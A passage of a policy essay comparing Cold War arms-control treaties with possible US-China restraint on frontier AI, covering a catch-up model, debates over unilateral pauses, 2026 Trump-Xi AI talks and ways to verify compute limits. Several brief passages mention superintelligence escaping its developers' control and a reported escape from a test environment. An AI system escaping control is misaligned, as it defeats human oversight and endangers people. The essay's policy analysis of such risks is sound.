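Russia also complained that the United States could fire cruise missiles from its MK-41 missile-defence launchers in Romania. In January 2019, according to press reports, Russian diplomats offered to show that the 9M729 could not fly so far if the United States would show that the launchers could not fire such missiles. The United States rejected this and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019.

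For about a decade, the United States complied with the treaty while Russia violated it. But the United States had given up only land-based missiles and still had many on ships, submarines and aircraft. Russia had these too, and had fired cruise missiles at Syria from ships in the Caspian Sea in 2015. Putting missiles on trucks made them easier to hide and freed up ships, but the several battalions that Russia had deployed by late 2018 did not transform the military balance in Europe. The treaty probably disadvantaged the United States more in Asia, where China, which never signed it, had built a large force of land-based medium-range missiles.

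The treaty also still restrained Russia somewhat. An earlier Congressional Research Service paper explains that some American analysts wanted to stay in because Russia could otherwise deploy enough new missiles to worry American allies in Europe and Asia. A government cannot easily build hundreds of a weapon it is hiding. After the treaty lapsed, both sides openly pursued such missiles. The United States tested a land-based cruise missile sixteen days later, firing it from a version of the MK-41, and in 2024 Russia fired a new medium-range ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

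The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, too early to catch the 9M729, and they might have missed it anyway. Russia said it was only slightly longer than a permitted missile, and inspectors cannot measure range by looking at a missile in a factory. American officials made this point when they refused to attend a Russian display of the missile's canister. Intelligence agencies detected the violation without inspectors, but the United States found no way to make Russia stop. The commission that the treaty had set up for such disputes met in November 2016 for the first time since 2003 and achieved nothing.

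### The landmine ban

Activists had more influence over the landmine treaty than over either of the others. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, and Canada's government led the diplomacy. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty bans the production, use, storage and transfer of mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them. Membership reached 166 countries in 2025, but Russia, China, the United States, India and Pakistan never joined.

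Whether a country joined the ban on antipersonnel mines depended more on military need than on its type of government. The United States, India and South Korea, all democracies, stayed out. Belarus, a dictatorship allied with Russia, joined in 2003 and destroyed more than three million mines. Still, the countries on NATO's eastern edge had given up a weapon that Russia kept and used extensively after invading Ukraine.

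In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of withdrawals from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025), said the country left because of its defence needs in a worsening security environment. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines.

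These five countries could leave with six months' notice, so the ban's main military disadvantage for them is the time and money they need to rebuild. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again, and Poland has said it might need a million, according to *Understanding Landmines*, a guide by the American Quaker lobby group FCNL. Russia did not attack any of them while they had no mines, so nobody can say whether the ban weakened their deterrence.

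Ukraine, the one member fighting a large invasion by a non-member, faced a harder problem because the treaty does not let a country leave while it is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members replied that it could not. At least on paper, this is the clearest example of a restraint that binds only one side.

In practice the ban constrained Ukraine less. According to UN News (2025), the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, and there are signs that Ukraine has used some, including mines apparently dropped by drones. Mines that only vehicles set off remain legal, and both armies have used them heavily. Dense Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, but they contained both kinds of mine, so it is hard to say how much the banned kind contributed.

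Inspections could not catch Russia breaking the treaty, because Russia never joined it. Among members, campaigners do much of the checking through Landmine Monitor, the annual report that found the signs of Ukrainian use. By their count, mines and munitions left over from fighting killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual figure since 2020. Several governments argued at the treaty's meeting in December 2025 that no military benefit justified such harm. The five countries that left the treaty, all of which border Russia, weighed the harm and the military benefit differently.

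### When democracies left or refused

The United States has often refused restraint. Activists persuaded much of the democratic world to ban landmines, but not the United States, which has the strongest army among the democracies. President Bill Clinton was an early champion of a ban, but his government declined to join because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that lets American commanders use mines anywhere in the world, provided the mines deactivate after a time.

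After more than six years of negotiations on adding inspections to the 1972 biological weapons ban, President George W. Bush's administration also rejected the draft agreement in 2001. It argued that the agreement would not catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of American companies and defensive research. The first objection has some force, given how well Soviet institutes hid weapons work behind vaccine work. But the rejection ended the main attempt to add verification to the ban, and the lack of verification had hurt the United States more than any other country.

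The clearest reversal was the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a treaty that American and Soviet physicists had helped to bring about. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Bush wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, which the treaty prohibited. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, and Russia wanted to keep the limits. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as his answer to the withdrawal. He may have wanted them anyway, but the withdrawal gave him an excuse to build them.

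## Whether one country's restraint on AI could become mutual

How long the United States could hold back on AI before China caught up depends on the size of the US lead, how sharply the United States slowed and whether China slowed too. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries normally advance at the same pace and one is eight months behind. If the leader halves its pace and the follower keeps its own, the gap shrinks by half a month each month and closes after 16 months.

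A follower that copied the leader's work would slow down as well, because it would have less to copy. Suppose that its pace falls by 0.3 of the leader's slowdown. The leader has slowed by 0.5, so the follower slows by 0.15 and keeps 0.85 of its usual pace. The gap then shrinks by only 0.35 of a month each month, and the follower needs about 23 months to catch up. The general formula is:

months until the follower catches up = lead ÷ (slowdown × (1 − response))

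The slowdown is the fraction of its pace the leader gives up, and the response is the fraction of that slowdown the follower matches.

| What the leader does | Follower's response | Months until the follower catches up | Delay the leader has gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves its pace | 0 | 16 | 8 months |
| Halves its pace | 0.3 | 23 | 11 months |
| Stops | 0 | 8 | 8 months |
| Stops | 0.3 | 11 | 11 months |
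| Either | 1 | Never | No limit |

A country that slows AI development alone can delay dangerous AI only by the length of its lead, whether it halves its pace or stops. A longer delay requires its rival to slow in response. With an eight-month lead, the country could gain five years only if its rival matched about 87 percent of its slowdown.

The follower's response can come from copying, which it does not control, or from a decision to slow down. Only a decision to slow down is mutual restraint. The example also assumes steady speeds, which is unrealistic if AI is accelerating its own development. A follower short of chips might normally advance more slowly than the leader, and would then take longer to catch up than the table shows.

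### How large the American lead is

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but warned that such estimates were uncertain. The company thought the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with those companies, and it has lobbied for these measures. The 2.7 percent performance gap that the Global Times cited from Stanford cannot be converted into months, because a gap of that size might take a week or a year to close.

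Even Anthropic's best case, 24 months, would buy only two years of delay from an independent rival, far less than Lifland wants.

China's chip shortage is easier to measure. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This overstates the shortage somewhat, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Chinese executives also call the shortage serious, and one at a large cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge".

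If Chinese companies have so much less computing power, it is surprising that their models are only months behind. Anthropic's explanation is that the companies have talented staff, exploit loopholes in the export controls and distil American models on a large scale. More efficient methods could also explain some of it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has trouble taking the term "distillation attackers" seriously and sympathises with Chinese developers of open-weight models. Neither he nor Anthropic gives a figure for how much of China's progress comes from copying, so the 0.3 in the example could be far too high or too low.

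Copying may also matter less at first than the example assumes. A follower that is months behind can keep learning from models the leader has already released, so an American slowdown might not affect it much until it had nearly caught up. It would then have to do more of the work itself, which suggests that China would catch up more easily than pull ahead.

Stopping the copying would lengthen the lead but make Chinese progress less dependent on American progress. If the lead in the example grew from 8 months to 12 while the response fell from 0.3 to zero, the leader could gain 12 months of delay instead of about 11. Tighter controls would help a leader much more if it intended to keep going at full speed.

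### Three ways to use the lead

Speaker Johnson and President Trump would not have the government slow development at all. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes an economic case against pausing now. He argues that AI companies can reduce the risks by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when a situation looks dangerous, but that only companies with a lead and some market power can afford to do so. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also thinks there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, sponsored the post, though he says that his views are independent.)

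If China would ignore American restraint, the United States loses nothing by refusing to slow down. But by refusing, it would never learn whether China would have responded. And if the danger came sooner than Decker expects, American companies would probably reach it first, without having slowed down.

Amodei's plan is to slow AI development without giving up the US lead, while keeping China short of chips. Its first two steps do not require China's cooperation, so if China did not respond, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to skip precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also expects talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead.

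A government that is behind in AI has good reason to refuse limits that would keep it there, and in September Chinese officials objected more to the chip controls than to the slowdown. The Soviet Union agreed to abolish its medium-range missiles only after NATO had deployed missiles that Moscow wanted removed. The closest American equivalent to those NATO missiles may be the chip controls, which Washington could offer to ease in return for verified limits. Amodei wants to keep the controls, and easing them would help Chinese companies advance faster if the limits failed.

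Several companies also share the American lead over China. In a critique titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong forum user CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic may have a lead of less than a month by the time it wants to pause. If Anthropic slowed alone, its American competitors would benefit first. The United States can therefore use its lead only if the leading American companies all slow together, and they would probably need government help to do that.

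Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause first and negotiate afterwards. They read Amodei as believing that the right choices at home could make the risk very small, but they think only an international agreement could provide enough time. Their view matches the five-year case in the example, where the lead alone provides far too little time and nearly everything depends on the rival's response.

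If China did not respond to an American pause, how much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how long Washington waited before giving up. A three-month pause would use up three months of the eight-month lead. After giving up on a deal, Lifland would also try to slow China by other means. Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for about eighteen months while the Americans went on testing. If a country with an eight-month lead in AI waited that long, it would end up ten months behind a rival that kept advancing independently. The Soviet Union could wait because its thousands of warheads worked as well as before.

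### The dispute over "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander's blog post *Against SURA* set off a long argument about unilateral pauses. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under Alexander's definition, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, companies that fear superintelligence must stop, their employees must quit, and a country that shares the fear must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not anyone else does the same. Alexander also defines SURA as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

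Alexander favours a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it will probably not happen. He therefore wants to protect the fallback, Plan C, which Vitalik summarises in four steps:

1. The companies that take the danger most seriously race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, those companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They devote themselves to making one AI as safe as they can.
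4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Alexander objects that SURA spoils Plan C, because if the careful companies stopped now, they would have no lead to use when it mattered most. He also thinks SURA makes even a worldwide pause less likely.

Buterin's reply uses a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C goes against this principle. Chinese officials could adopt the same plan with their own companies as the responsible ones, and both countries would accelerate for the sake of safety.

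In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments. His second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to arrange one.

Irving's conditional pause, which ends if nobody follows, is the strongest answer to Alexander. Alexander's definition leaves out plans of this kind, which Irving says Alexander admits deep in the post. Irving adds that a company pausing alone could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is far easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. It might stop only its large training runs, or its small experiments on new capabilities as well, and adjust the terms as others joined.

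But Irving does not think companies would accept a conditional pause more readily than a simple one, because their rivals' reactions would be ambiguous and companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence. Governments would have even more trouble interpreting their rivals' reactions. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models private. If fewer strong Chinese models appeared after an American pause, officials in Washington could not easily tell whether China had slowed down or become more secretive.

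Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two camps are smaller than they look. He agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for a worldwide pause to fail, but expects moderate versions of stopping and speaking out to improve the odds under both plans.

If China did not respond, SURA as Alexander defines it would let an independent follower pass the leader after eight months in the example. Under Irving's pause, the country would lose only as much time as the trial lasted, provided somebody was willing to end the pause. Plan C does not need China's cooperation, but its companies must recognise the right moment to stop, agree on it with their competitors, and make superintelligence safe in the time left.

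How much it matters to be overtaken depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Someone who expects it to escape control no matter who builds it would see little benefit in building it first, and would take large risks for a chance of mutual restraint. Someone who agrees with Decker that companies can manage the danger would fear Chinese dominance more. These two people could accept every number in the example and still disagree about whether to pause.

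### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments' accounts, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are otherwise nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions a limit on what either country builds.

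Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would take place in November. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it had no public rules. Nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

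On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next stage of AI talks with China. The two sides would share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said the talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". They involved no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later it was still not public who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

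Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. Afterwards, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the most specific result, an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns military uses of AI, so a company could build superintelligence without violating it.

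*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) described a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. This is weak evidence of restraint, because guardrails have no effect until somebody specifies what a company may not do.

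Chips remained the main obstacle. Washington tightened restrictions on advanced AI chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to the same account. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two sides had not resolved their disputes over chips and export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who saw the new curbs as a threat to the truce. The leaders may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

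The agreements so far are more like the early Cold War steps to avoid accidents than like the INF Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building warheads for more than twenty years. The AI channel could still have some effect on later restraint, because a government that learned quickly about serious accidents abroad would have better evidence of the danger. Chinese officials already cite an escape from a test environment in their safety guidance.

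### Missiles and AI as things to limit

| | Euromissiles | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors could count | Missiles, launchers and bases | Chips and data centres, but not ideas or copies of a model |
| Who controls them | Governments | Mostly private companies, under strong state influence in China |
| Time to build | Four years from NATO's decision to the first missiles | Months for a new model, often a year or more for a large data centre |
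| Other uses | None | The same chips and models serve ordinary customers |
| Effect of a pause | Existing missiles still deter | The leader's advantage shrinks |
| Danger to the owner | Mainly an enemy's response | Also losing control of the system |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors watch | Nobody can prove that no copy survives |

The difference in speed matters most for the claim that the constraint is one-sided. The missile talks opened in November 1981 and produced a treaty in December 1987. AI negotiations that took six years would last several times longer than any plausible American lead. This helps explain why Lifland wants the pause to come before the talks. A quick, crude limit might also do more good than a carefully drafted treaty that arrived too late.

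Beijing could carry out an agreement more easily than Washington because it can overrule its private companies quickly, while an American president would probably need legislation from Congress to impose a lasting limit on AI development. A Chinese official might reasonably ask whether an American commitment would survive the next election. Moscow faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when NATO's offers depended on parliaments that might refuse to host its missiles.

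Restraint could be easier with AI than it was with missiles, because countries did not usually fear that their own missiles would turn against them. If Chinese leaders came to believe that a superintelligent system might escape their control, they would have a reason to hold back even if the United States did not. Their own standards committee has warned them of this danger. If both sides held this fear, each might prefer to stop as long as the other did, and the main difficulty would be trust. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. The character who supports a pause concedes two serious worries, that China might refuse or that it might agree and secretly cheat.

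### Checking an AI limit

Counting chips and data centres is the closest equivalent to counting missiles. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide from satellites. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start with sales records and compare them with the chips they found. Smuggling, growing Chinese chip production or training runs spread over many small sites would make the count less reliable.

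Counting chips does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same chips can do both. The INF negotiators faced a similar problem with the SS-20, which was built in the same factory as a permitted missile, and solved it by stationing monitors outside. Larsen and Dean's proposed 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research would need more intrusive monitoring, since auditors would have to check logs of how each company used its chips. In a treaty with China, both countries would have to trust the auditors with valuable commercial and military secrets.

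Waiting periods would be even harder to verify from outside. A company could claim to be waiting while its researchers used the new model in private. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed might catch this at an American company, but Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on people working inside it under American law. China would also have to admit comparable observers to its own companies. Anyone can check compliance with a ban on releasing powerful models to the public, but such a ban would not restrict the most worrying research.

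The more a country could gain by cheating, the better the checks must be. Russia hid a banned missile for years without transforming the military balance in Europe. A hidden AI project with a few percent of a country's chips would probably advance slowly, so inspectors who could find only large violations might still be useful. But a better algorithm could make up for some of the missing chips, and inspectors cannot count algorithms as they can chips. AI violations are harder to detect than missiles, which need visible factories and bases, but easier to detect than germ weapons, which Soviet scientists developed in apparently civilian institutes.

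Beijing could check an American pause more easily than Washington could check a Chinese one, because American employees talk to reporters and public companies must tell investors about major changes. This openness would help the United States show that its restraint was real, though the one-sided constraint claim treats it as a weakness. Beijing might still not be convinced. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, KGB officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American programme was continuing.

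In 1986, American and Soviet scientists set up seismic stations without waiting for a test ban. AI researchers could similarly start small, by testing at one data centre in each country whether they could confirm how its operators used the chips without learning the companies' secrets. They would need permission from both governments, and American export controls might prevent them from sharing some of the equipment.
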